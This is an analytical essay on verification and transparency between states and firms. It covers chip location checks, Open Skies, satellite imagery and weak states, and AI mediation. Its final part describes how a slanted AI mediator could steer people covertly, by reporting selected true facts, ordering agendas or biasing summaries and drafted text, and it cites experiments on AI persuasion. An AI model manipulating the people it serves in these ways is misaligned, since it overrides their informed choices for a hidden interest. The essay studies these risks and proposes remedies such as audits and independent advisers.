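The American government wants to know whether chips sold abroad stay where the buyer said they would. One proposal is to have each chip help prove its location. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

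The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. A fast reply therefore proves the chip is nearby, while a slow one might only mean a bad connection. The method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-funded states.

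In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department six months from enactment to require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. It would also require exporters to report any chips that ended up somewhere other than their intended destination. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and was concerned that someone could shut chips down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back doors.

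A chip's rough location reveals little, and a buyer who has told the truth loses little by sharing it. China's objection is stronger on reciprocity, because American officials would track chips in other countries while nobody tracked chips in the United States. It is also reasonable to worry about later uses, because years of replies would show when a data centre grew or lost power. If the same software could also report what a chip was computing, or stop the chip on command, the location check would become both a panopticon and a chokepoint. A law could limit the check to location, but foreign owners would still need a way to confirm that the software did nothing else.

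### From firms to citizens

Governments can also use verification tools against their own people. Forethought's structured transparency software, meant to catch officials who lie, could compare citizens' tax returns or benefit claims with their private messages. A government would need access to the messages but little new technology.

Records about firms also contain information about people. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and reports whether the employee is fit for work. Someone should check that the system gets this right, but the obvious way for an employer to check is to read the medical records. The employee would then lose privacy because of a safeguard meant to control the AI.

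Enforcing rules for AI companies could subject other people to surveillance. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and standard intelligence gathering, and acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. A warrant names a suspect or a place, but intelligence agencies searching for a secret laboratory don't yet know whom they are looking for, so they may have to examine the purchases and communications of many people who have nothing to do with AI.

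Governments may promise to use data for one purpose and later change their minds. In 2020, Singapore's ministers said that data from the country's contact-tracing app would be used only to trace infections. In January 2021, the government acknowledged that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted police access to investigations of serious crimes, but people had already joined under the original promise.

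A company under inspection can hire lawyers and bargain over access, and a state can leave a treaty. Most citizens can do neither, and they rarely get to inspect the government in return. If they also can't find out what a system has concluded about them or challenge its conclusions in court, the system gives officials the kind of uncontrolled power that Pettit calls domination, even over people it never flags. Legal limits therefore need to cover the tool as well as the data, so that officials can't use software approved for auditing a ministry to search private messages without a new law.

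### Letting out only the answer

Physicists have worked for decades on how to check a nuclear warhead without learning its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) tests a device that compares an object with a known sample and measures only the features both sides agreed on. The device could tell highly enriched uranium, which bombs use, from a fake made of depleted uranium. It uses simple analogue circuits because the parts of a digital chip are too small to inspect completely. But no state has verified the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

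Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose something similar for AI data centres. Devices on every cable into and out of the building compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the contents. The inspectors get the codes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors can pick codes and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it without exposing it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which the inspectors pick at random and the facility can report only in a format that both sides chose beforehand.

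Inspectors can catch cheating by checking a small random sample of records. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work and the facility can recognise it, a random sample of 300 will include at least one such record about 95% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the method works only in data centres that the inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its estimate that outsiders can detect a site with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and nobody has established the smallest site that could be found. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical limits do.

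Sealed chips would be more convenient. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a developer's secret model is tested on an evaluator's secret questions inside an encrypted part of a chip, so neither side sees the other's material. This suits parties who both trust the chip's maker. The H100 has such a feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that it needs more research before it can support regulation or treaties. China would also have to trust an American chip. A more optimistic article in Lawfare suggests that cryptographic methods could let the United States and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets. These methods could verify a precise claim, such as the size of a training run, but the two countries would still have to agree on what the treaty should limit and what happens to a country that breaks it.

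Institutions can help with problems the technology doesn't solve. A third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival may infiltrate the third party, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. Hiring inspectors as UN employees makes this harder, though governments can still recruit them as spies. Vaynman suggests that rivals build monitoring tools together from the start, so that each knows what the tools can do. Scientists from many countries spent two decades jointly developing methods to verify the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI is advancing too fast for that and recommends short rounds of joint testing that start before politicians negotiate.

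Joint work also gives the inspected side the expertise to protect itself. Iraq's technicians were free to take UNSCOM's relay stations apart and often did, but if Gellman's sources were right, they never found the antennas. Weaker states may often be in this position, so they have good reason to insist on equipment simple enough for their own engineers to check.

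## Whether transparency helps weaker or stronger states

Scholars and governments disagree about whether weaker or stronger states gain more when each can see the other's forces. A weak state whose engineers can't check the inspectors' equipment might do better to refuse inspections, but refusing could also mean losing the chance to see its stronger neighbour's forces.

The case that transparency helps the weaker state has three premises:

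1. Strong states already have spies and satellites, so shared monitoring tells them little and tells weak states a lot.
2. When others are watching, a strong state finds it harder to launch a surprise attack, or to bully a neighbour and deny it.
3. Third parties who can see what happened will judge it, and some will help the victim.

The opposing case also has three:

1. Weak states deter attacks partly by hiding how few weapons they have, or where they keep them.
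2. A strong state can destroy or threaten whatever it can find.
3. A weak state can do little with what it learns about a strong one.

The two opening premises are in tension. If the strong state already sees everything, the weak state has no secrets left to lose. How much transparency hurts the weak state therefore depends largely on what the strong state doesn't yet know.

### Open Skies

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange military blueprints and let each other's planes photograph their territory. Neither country had satellites yet. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen recorded in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected the idea within hours, saying it would only help the two intelligence services confirm the fragments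 of information they already had. Eisenhower replied that such knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

Khrushchev's son Sergei gave another reason for the refusal in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* (Khrushchev, 2025). His father thought the Americans might strike first if they saw how weak his forces were. In such cases, opacity works as a deterrent because the enemy can't tell how few weapons a state has, or can't be sure of destroying all of them.

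The Soviet refusal didn't keep the Americans out. They sent the first U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956 and continued the flights until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. Satellites took over that August. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, sketched a small surprise attack that might destroy the Soviet nuclear force on the ground. President Kennedy never ordered it, but his government announced that it knew the United States was far ahead, which ended a bluff Khrushchev had used in the Berlin crisis. Khrushchev's fear therefore had some basis, although the exposure weakened his bargaining position and did not lead to an attack.

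President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and 24 of the eventual members of the Open Skies treaty signed it in March 1992. According to *Peter Jones's Open Skies* (The Page 99 Test, 2014), which discusses a history of the negotiations, one of Bush's aims was to let smaller nations monitor events for themselves. Both superpowers had satellites by then, so they would learn little from the flights.

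*The Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2021) describes rules that let a member fly an unarmed plane over any part of another member's territory on 72 hours' notice, with the host's officials on board. The cameras could show objects down to about 30 centimetres, enough to see military forces but not the details of their electronics. Both countries received the pictures, and any other member could buy them. Most members had no observation satellites of their own.

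Allies could also use the treaty's pictures openly because everyone could look at them, whereas Washington is reluctant to show its best satellite images even to friends. In Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020), the historian James Cameron cites Jim Mattis, who as US defence secretary called the pictures a key visual aid in talks with allies and Russia about the 2014 crisis in Ukraine.

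The treaty supports the first case, but the smaller members couldn't keep it going by themselves. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic. In May 2020, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave. As The Moscow Times (2020) reported, he also accused Russia of using the pictures to plan strikes on American and European infrastructure. (An American admiral had said in 2016 that they added only incrementally to what Russia could learn in other ways.)

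Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States. Sixteen European members rejected its ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. NATO members don't fly over one another, and only eight of the 32 remaining members had certified aircraft. The treaty lost much of its value to the states that needed it most because the two strongest members left.

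### Hiding a small arsenal

Chinese officials have long refused to say how many nuclear weapons China has. They argue that the United States and Russia, which have far more, should disarm first, and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first matters more than a count of its warheads. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin has explained that the secrecy has a military purpose, because an enemy that doesn't know how many missiles exist can't be sure it has destroyed them all.

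A little arithmetic shows when this matters. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an attacker can destroy any missile it finds. If the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. If better sensors raise the chance for each missile to 99%, the chance of finding all 20 jumps to about 82%. A country with 400 missiles would still be fairly safe, because the chance of finding every one would be only about 2%. (This treats each search as independent. A single flaw in the camouflage could give away many missiles at once.)

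Secrecy therefore protects small arsenals much more than large ones, and China's argument for it has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by 2024. China also failed to hide part of that growth. In 2021, private American researchers used commercial satellite images to find more than 200 missile silos under construction in China's western deserts.

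The argument still has merit for states with less protection. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told American interrogators that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his refusal to readmit inspectors. His secrecy may have helped deter Iran, but it also helped convince the United States that he still had banned weapons.

A state can also demand openness to apply pressure. James Marquardt argues that the United States routinely uses calls for military transparency to discipline its rivals, and so adds to the tension that openness is supposed to reduce.

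### Do satellites prevent attacks?

Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested the effect of reconnaissance satellites in a 2021 article, which they summarised for the Lowy Institute. They combined records of which states had these satellites with data on military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. States with satellites were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. The result held after the researchers accounted for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

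They think satellites work by removing surprise. A human spy becomes useless once the target knows about the spying, but a satellite doesn't. Its owner can tell everyone about the surveillance, and a would-be attacker has to plan accordingly.

The result is weaker evidence about small states than it may seem. Few countries had reconnaissance satellites during most of those years, and the ones that had them longest were nuclear powers, which others rarely attack on a large scale. Even with statistical controls, it is hard to separate the effect of the satellites from the effect of everything else those countries had. The result also comes from comparing states that own satellites with states that don't, so it can't show whether being watched makes a country safer.

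Early and Gartzke write that satellites also help attackers, but because everyone knows this, the advantage usually leads to concessions instead of war. If so, a fall in attacks could mean either that weak states are safer or that they give in sooner, like the restaurants that were never attacked because the extortioner knew exactly what each could pay.

### Images for sale

Commercial images became widely available only around 2000, so the study covers about a decade of them. Early and Gartzke did find some evidence, in what they call a limited test, that these images also reduce the risk of attack. They described it in Good Authority in January 2022, while Russian troops were visibly massing around Ukraine. They suggested that Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the invasion Russia would need without surprise.

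Russia invaded the next month. In 360info, Early and Gartzke answered that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. That is fair, since one war can't disprove a statistical tendency. But seeing the troops could not make up for Ukraine's lack of an ally bound to fight for it.

The images helped more once the war began. Western governments used them to build support for sanctions. They also gave Ukraine the positions of Russian columns, which Ukrainian soldiers then attacked with Western anti-tank missiles. Commercial images taken before Russian troops withdrew from Bucha showed bodies in the streets, contradicting Moscow's denials. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) point out in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that private owners of such images can now make disclosures that governments once controlled.

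Being able to show the world what happened doesn't guarantee a remedy. Since 2023, the Philippine coast guard has published videos of Chinese ships blocking its boats and firing water cannon at them in the South China Sea. Other governments condemned China, and several signed defence agreements with the Philippines, but the Chinese ships kept coming back. (China, the weaker side in nuclear arms, is much the stronger one here.)

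Buyers of satellite images also depend on the sellers. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and France then stopped selling them. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with it and suspended its access to commercial images on an American government platform. The United States resumed sharing intelligence days later, after Ukraine backed an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine had a partial substitute for the images because donors had paid for the use of a Finnish company's radar satellite in 2022.

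The images also help attackers. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) notes that armies now use both military and commercial sensors to aim large numbers of precision weapons, which makes deception harder. A small army that once survived by hiding its reserves may lose more from this than a large army that can replace its reserves.

### Which technologies expose the weak most

How much a state reveals to inspectors also depends on which technology they are inspecting. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied attempts to limit 24 weapons technologies and compared the technologies on two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.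 Inspectors see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites can check most limits | Warships, tanks and aircraft: states count from outside or restrict inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: inspectors must go inside, but learn little about other forces | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: inspectors must go inside and learn a great deal |

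Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". It contains five technologies, and states reached a treaty on only one of them, biological weapons, which lacks workable verification. They expect military AI to fall into the same group, and suggest that governments regulate how states use it instead of what they have.

Their theory explains whether states reach a deal, not who gains from it, but it suggests where weak states are most at risk. An inspector in a drone factory could learn which workshops a country would depend on in a war, and a small country may have only two or three. Great powers can refuse such inspections, but a defeated or isolated state may have to accept them, as Iraq did with UNSCOM.

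Nuclear inspections are easier for a weak state to accept, and may protect it. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they mentioned no danger to their defences. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack.

West Germany and Khrushchev's Soviet Union were both weaker than their rivals, but they needed opposite things. A state gains by showing what weapons it has if it might be attacked because its rival overestimates them, and by hiding what it has if it might be attacked because it is an easy target. Saddam's Iraq faced both dangers, from different enemies.

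### Who can collect, interpret, act and refuse

Which side gains from greater transparency depends on who can collect information, who can interpret it, who can act on it, and who must submit to inspection. AI affects some of these factors much more than others.

Thirty-eight countries already had satellites for surveillance or remote sensing in 2018, according to a US Air Force report cited by Wilson (2021). AI can help a small state choose where to point a satellite, or use phone videos and ships' transponder signals. But AI can't replace a satellite, and a supplier can still cut off a state that has to buy satellite images.

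AI changes interpretation most. Suppose a small state buys 10,000 images a day and one analyst can examine 100 of them. The state needs 100 analysts to examine every image, but only one if software picks out the 1% worth checking.

However, weaker and stronger states are usually looking for different things. A small state that fears invasion is looking for thousands of vehicles near its border, and can miss half of them and still be warned. A strong state that wants to disarm a small nuclear power has to find every launcher. Cheap, fairly good software is enough to detect an invasion force, so small states may benefit early. Further improvements would then add little to their warning but could raise the stronger state's chance of finding each launcher from 90% to 99%.

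AI does less to help states act on what they learn. A skipper who reads the harbour owner's books may learn how the owner cheats, but needs a court or another harbour to do anything about it. States need armed force, a market large enough that closing it would hurt the other side, or friends who have these. AI can make evidence quicker to assemble and easier to check, which helps where third parties are already willing to act. But it may make them less willing if they start to suspect that every inconvenient picture is fake.

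Politics mostly determines which states must submit to inspection, but AI can change which inspections strong states think are worth demanding. In 1955, the Soviet Union proposed stationing inspectors at ports and airfields. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower thought this impractical because it required so many inspectors. Cameras and software could now do much of that work. Two rivals could use them to watch each other's ports, or one great power could make twenty small states accept them while keeping its own ports closed to inspection.

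Transparency is most likely to help the weaker state when the stronger one already knows its secrets or mistakenly fears it, when the threat is something large, such as a massing army, and when somebody able to help will act on the evidence. The weaker state also needs a source of information that the stronger one can't shut off. Transparency helps the stronger state when the weaker one relies on a few hidden weapons, when the stronger one can strike what it finds, or when only weak states have to be transparent.

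A weak state can therefore want a lot of transparency about troop movements and very little about its missile launchers. The Open Skies rules came close to offering that, since the cameras could photograph an army but the 72 hours' notice gave the host time to move a launcher. Continuous satellite coverage, with software analyzing the images as they arrive, would take that time away.

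## When mediation is really persuasion

Parties who negotiate through a mediator depend on what the mediator tells them, unlike a state that can use its own satellite to assess a neighbour's army. A biased mediator can therefore lead them to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

Suppose the harbour owner wants $900 a month for a berth, and the skipper of a small boat thinks this is too much. An AI mediator talks to each of them privately. It learns that the skipper lands fish at night, when the quay is empty, and proposes a night berth for $600. This is mediation, because the mediator has found terms that suit both sides without trying to change either one's mind. It could instead tell the skipper about three boats that left the harbour and went bankrupt, leave out two that left and prospered, and get the skipper to sign at $900. Everything it said would be true, but it would have changed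 the skipper's beliefs to fit the owner's terms. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which sets it apart from payments and threats.

Honest mediators change beliefs too. If the skipper wrongly thinks the next harbour has free berths, the mediator should say so. What matters is whether it would also have passed on a fact that gave the skipper a reason to leave. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly, but three questions help:

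- Whose aims does the mediator serve? If it earns a fee only when the parties sign, it has a reason to push them into signing.
- Do both parties know those aims?
- Would it ever report that no deal is best? If the skipper would do better in another harbour, a mediator should be able to say so.

### Persuading someone who knows the rule

Knowing that a mediator is biased doesn't fully protect a party. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must honestly report the result to a judge. The judge reasons perfectly and knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, but the prosecutor still gets more convictions by designing the investigation well.

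The same numbers apply to a mediator. Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed deals are good for the skipper and 70 are bad, and only the mediator can tell which. The skipper gains $100 from a good deal and loses $100 from a bad one, so he or she signs only if the chance of a good deal is at least 0.5. Without a mediator, that chance is 0.3, so the skipper never signs.

A mediator whose goal is to get signatures recommends all 30 good deals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the recommended deals are then good, which is just enough for the skipper to sign.

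| Mediator | Good deals signed | Bad deals signed | Skipper's gain per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Honest | 30 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Wants signatures | 30 | 30 | $0 |

The skipper signs 60% of the deals while knowing that only 30% of them are good. Each decision to sign is reasonable, but on average the skipper gains nothing from having the mediator. So a party's informed consent doesn't show that a mediator has helped it.

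In general, if a share p of deals is good and the party will sign only if a deal has at least a probability t of being good, where t is larger than p, the mediator can get signatures on a share p / t of all deals. If a bad deal cost the skipper three times what a good one brings, t would be 0.75 and the share would fall to 40%. The skipper would still gain nothing on average, because the mediator would again recommend as many bad deals as it could without losing the skipper's signature.

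The skipper can do better by committing in advance to a stricter standard. With the original payoffs, suppose the skipper follows a mediator only if at least three quarters of its recommended deals are good. The mediator can then add only 10 bad deals to the 30 good ones, and the skipper gains $2,000. This works only if the mediator believes that the skipper would refuse a recommendation with a 60% chance of being good, even though signing would be profitable on average.

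In the model, the party knows the mediator's rule and the mediator can't misreport what the rule produces. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who can't commit to a rule in this way can never do better against a rational listener, so 60% is an upper limit, though real people may not know the rule and may reason badly. Published code that both sides can check would come close to meeting the model's conditions. It would prove that the mediator follows its rule, but a slanted rule is most persuasive when the other side can trust the mediator to follow it.

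An owner might also secretly override the rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies this problem using a central bank that usually follows its announced reporting policy but sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants. Suppose the harbour owner sometimes makes the mediator recommend a deal regardless of its merits, and the skipper knows how often this happens but not when. If it happens in at most three sevenths of cases, the owner can still get signatures on 60% of deals by announcing a more honest rule for the rest. Beyond that point, even a perfectly honest rule can't make up for the overrides, and the skipper stops signing altogether, even if the signing rate had held steady until then.

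### Agendas and summaries

A mediator can also steer people without changing what they believe about any proposal. Suppose three skippers must choose between a shorter season, a smaller catch and a closed fishing area. Their rankings are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Shorter season | Smaller catch | Closed area |
| Ben | Smaller catch | Closed area | Shorter season |
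| Cara | Closed area | Shorter season | Smaller catch |

A majority prefers a shorter season to a smaller catch, a smaller catch to a closed area, and a closed area to a shorter season. If the mediator wants the closed area, it holds the vote between the other two first. The shorter season wins and then loses to the closed area. By changing the order, the mediator could get any of the three outcomes from the same honest votes.

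In a two-party deal, the mediator can do much the same by choosing which proposal to make. The two fishing companies from the earlier example can share 100 if they agree and get 20 each if they don't. If the mediator proposes only a 70–30 split, the second company is still better off accepting, and it may never learn that an even split was available.

A mediator can also steer people through its summaries, especially when the parties never talk directly. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) tested mock search pages on four disputed topics in an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. People also underestimate this influence. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they relied more on user reviews than on AI summaries, but the summaries were the stronger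 influence about twice as often as participants said they were.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation. Google DeepMind researchers built a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members ranked those statements, criticised the winner in writing, and received revised versions.

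In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers chose one person in each of 75 six-person groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were amateurs. Their statements were also shorter, but participants still endorsed the machine's more after the researchers adjusted for length.

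Opinions within groups also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously on which side to support rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change. Minorities kept some influence. They made up 29% of members on average and had a weight of about 36% in the revised statements.

The Habermas Machine does fairly well on openness, since participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. But Tessler and colleagues trained it to maximise endorsement, and it always returned a statement. The statement could describe a disagreement, but the system could not stop and report that a group would do better without a statement.

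The hardest result to interpret comes from an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups had moved further when the machine's statements leaned one way, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.15). This is some evidence against a slant, but the estimate was in the direction of an effect, and a moderate effect is still consistent with the data. The check also measured only which side a statement favoured, so it could have missed a slant in the choice of reasons.

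Critics object to the goal of AI mediation as well as its execution. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the aim of deliberation, so a system that optimises for consensus may work against the free exchange it is supposed to support. Palomo Hernández argues that the designers' choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

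*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* replies that the voting rule is at least explicit, and that designers could change it to give minorities more weight. It also concedes that the system had no special mechanism for making the candidate statements diverse. If every statement leaves out someone's main concern, a fair vote among them has the same weakness as the skippers' votes.

### Later trials

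More recent trials find that AI mediators can improve the tone of a discussion but have much less effect on the outcome. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a bitter dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the buyer. Each pair had a GPT-5 mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
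|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, but not after the human mediator's. The AI also seemed to help the two sides create more joint value when they cared about different things, although this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

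The experiment couldn't test whether a mediator would advise against a bad deal. Hale and Gratch scored every walk-away as zero for both sides, so no agreement could score worse than leaving. Human mediators earned a bonus only if the parties agreed. Calming people down isn't always in their interest. In the extortion experiments, anger at unfair treatment may have been one reason people refused terms that a purely calculating player would have accepted.

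AI can improve the mood of a group without shifting power within it, as a study of workplace hierarchy shows. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI system argued against the emerging majority view. In others, it passed on the junior's views in its own words. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction, but across all conditions, including groups without AI, 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preferences. Juniors whose views the AI passed on felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed the messages as machine-written.

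AI facilitation showed no clearer benefit when groups were allocating real money. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided $7,200 between charities, and AI facilitators did not significantly improve the group outcome the researchers measured.

### How far AI can move opinions

AI systems that try to persuade have clearer effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged nine minutes and, across the conditions tested, moved people's agreement with a statement by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5. A month after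 one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by only about 0.4 points. Making many factual claims worked much better, but the claims were less reliable. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy probably didn't add to the persuasive effect, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more convincing.

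One of the most effective persuasion methods works much like the Habermas Machine. At each turn, one model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The Habermas Machine also generates many texts and uses a second model to choose between them, but it looks for statements that people will endorse. Its owner could change what the second model predicts so that it instead picks statements that move people towards a chosen position.

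Attitudes towards election candidates move less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that favoured one candidate in the 2024 American presidential election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

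Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will sit through long political arguments with an AI system outside a paid study. An AI mediator would hold the parties' attention more easily, because they need it to settle their dispute. But people with their own money at stake may check its claims more carefully than survey participants do.

### Hidden slant

The chatbots in those experiments argued openly for a position, whereas a slanted mediator would appear to users to be helping with something else. The closest evidence comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text for only one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

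Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people (abstract in beSpacific, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, 2026). Participants wrote with a biased AI writing assistant about topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce it.

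A mediator that drafts each side's messages or proposes wording for an agreement does much the same job as these assistants. Its owner may not intend any slant. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that apparently neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer. If one company's model mediates for a whole industry, the same slant could affect thousands of contracts.

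### Can a biased mediator be more credible?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that bias can help a mediator. Suppose the larger fishing company threatens a price war, and the smaller one wants to know whether it is bluffing. A mediator that cares only about getting a deal will say the threat is real either way, because fear makes the smaller company more likely to sign. The smaller company therefore has no reason to believe the mediator.

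A mediator that favours the smaller company would advise it to hold out if the threat were a bluff, so the company has good reason to believe this mediator when it advises giving way. In June 1999, Russia's envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade with Finland's president to present terms for ending NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Russia had opposed the bombing, so Slobodan Milošević had reason to take its envoy's support for the terms seriously. He accepted them the next day, although Yugoslavia's losses and the risk of a ground invasion may have mattered more.

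This argument supports an open bias towards the listener. The larger company has no similar reason to trust a mediator that favours its rival, and a hidden bias gives neither side a reason to trust the mediator. The mediator must also want to avoid a price war, or it would call every threat a bluff. In later work on building trust, Kydd favours mediators without a strong bias, because one that leans too far towards either side is a poor source on whether the other side will keep its word.

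The argument also depends on the mediator being free to lie. If both companies can verify that an AI mediator reports threats accurately, they don't need to infer its honesty from its loyalties, though they would still need to know what it leaves out.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it is weak alone. In the model, the skipper already knows the mediator's rule and still gains nothing. The warnings about biased writing assistants didn't work either. Disclosure can also drive people away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *First Impressions* suggests showing people afterwards which source moved them, which may help more than telling them to be careful. Disclosure is most useful when a party can respond by choosing another mediator.

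Each side could instead have its own adviser to check the mediator's recommendations. In the model, an adviser that could recognise bad deals would remove all 30 from the 60 recommended, and the skipper would gain the full $3,000. But the mediator may base its recommendations on information that the other side shared in confidence, which the adviser can't see. The richer party may also have a better adviser, as with negotiating agents. A cheap adviser that catches only half the bad deals would still leave the skipper $1,500 better off.

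Auditors can look for a slant across many cases, which no single user can do. Suppose an honest but imperfect mediator recommends a bad deal 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the slanted one. Among 20 recommended deals, the slanted mediator has about a 94% chance of recommending seven or more bad ones, and the honest mediator has about a 0.2% chance. But it may take years to learn which deals were bad. Auditors can get faster answers by inventing disputes in which no deal is best, or by swapping the parties' roles to see whether the advice changes.

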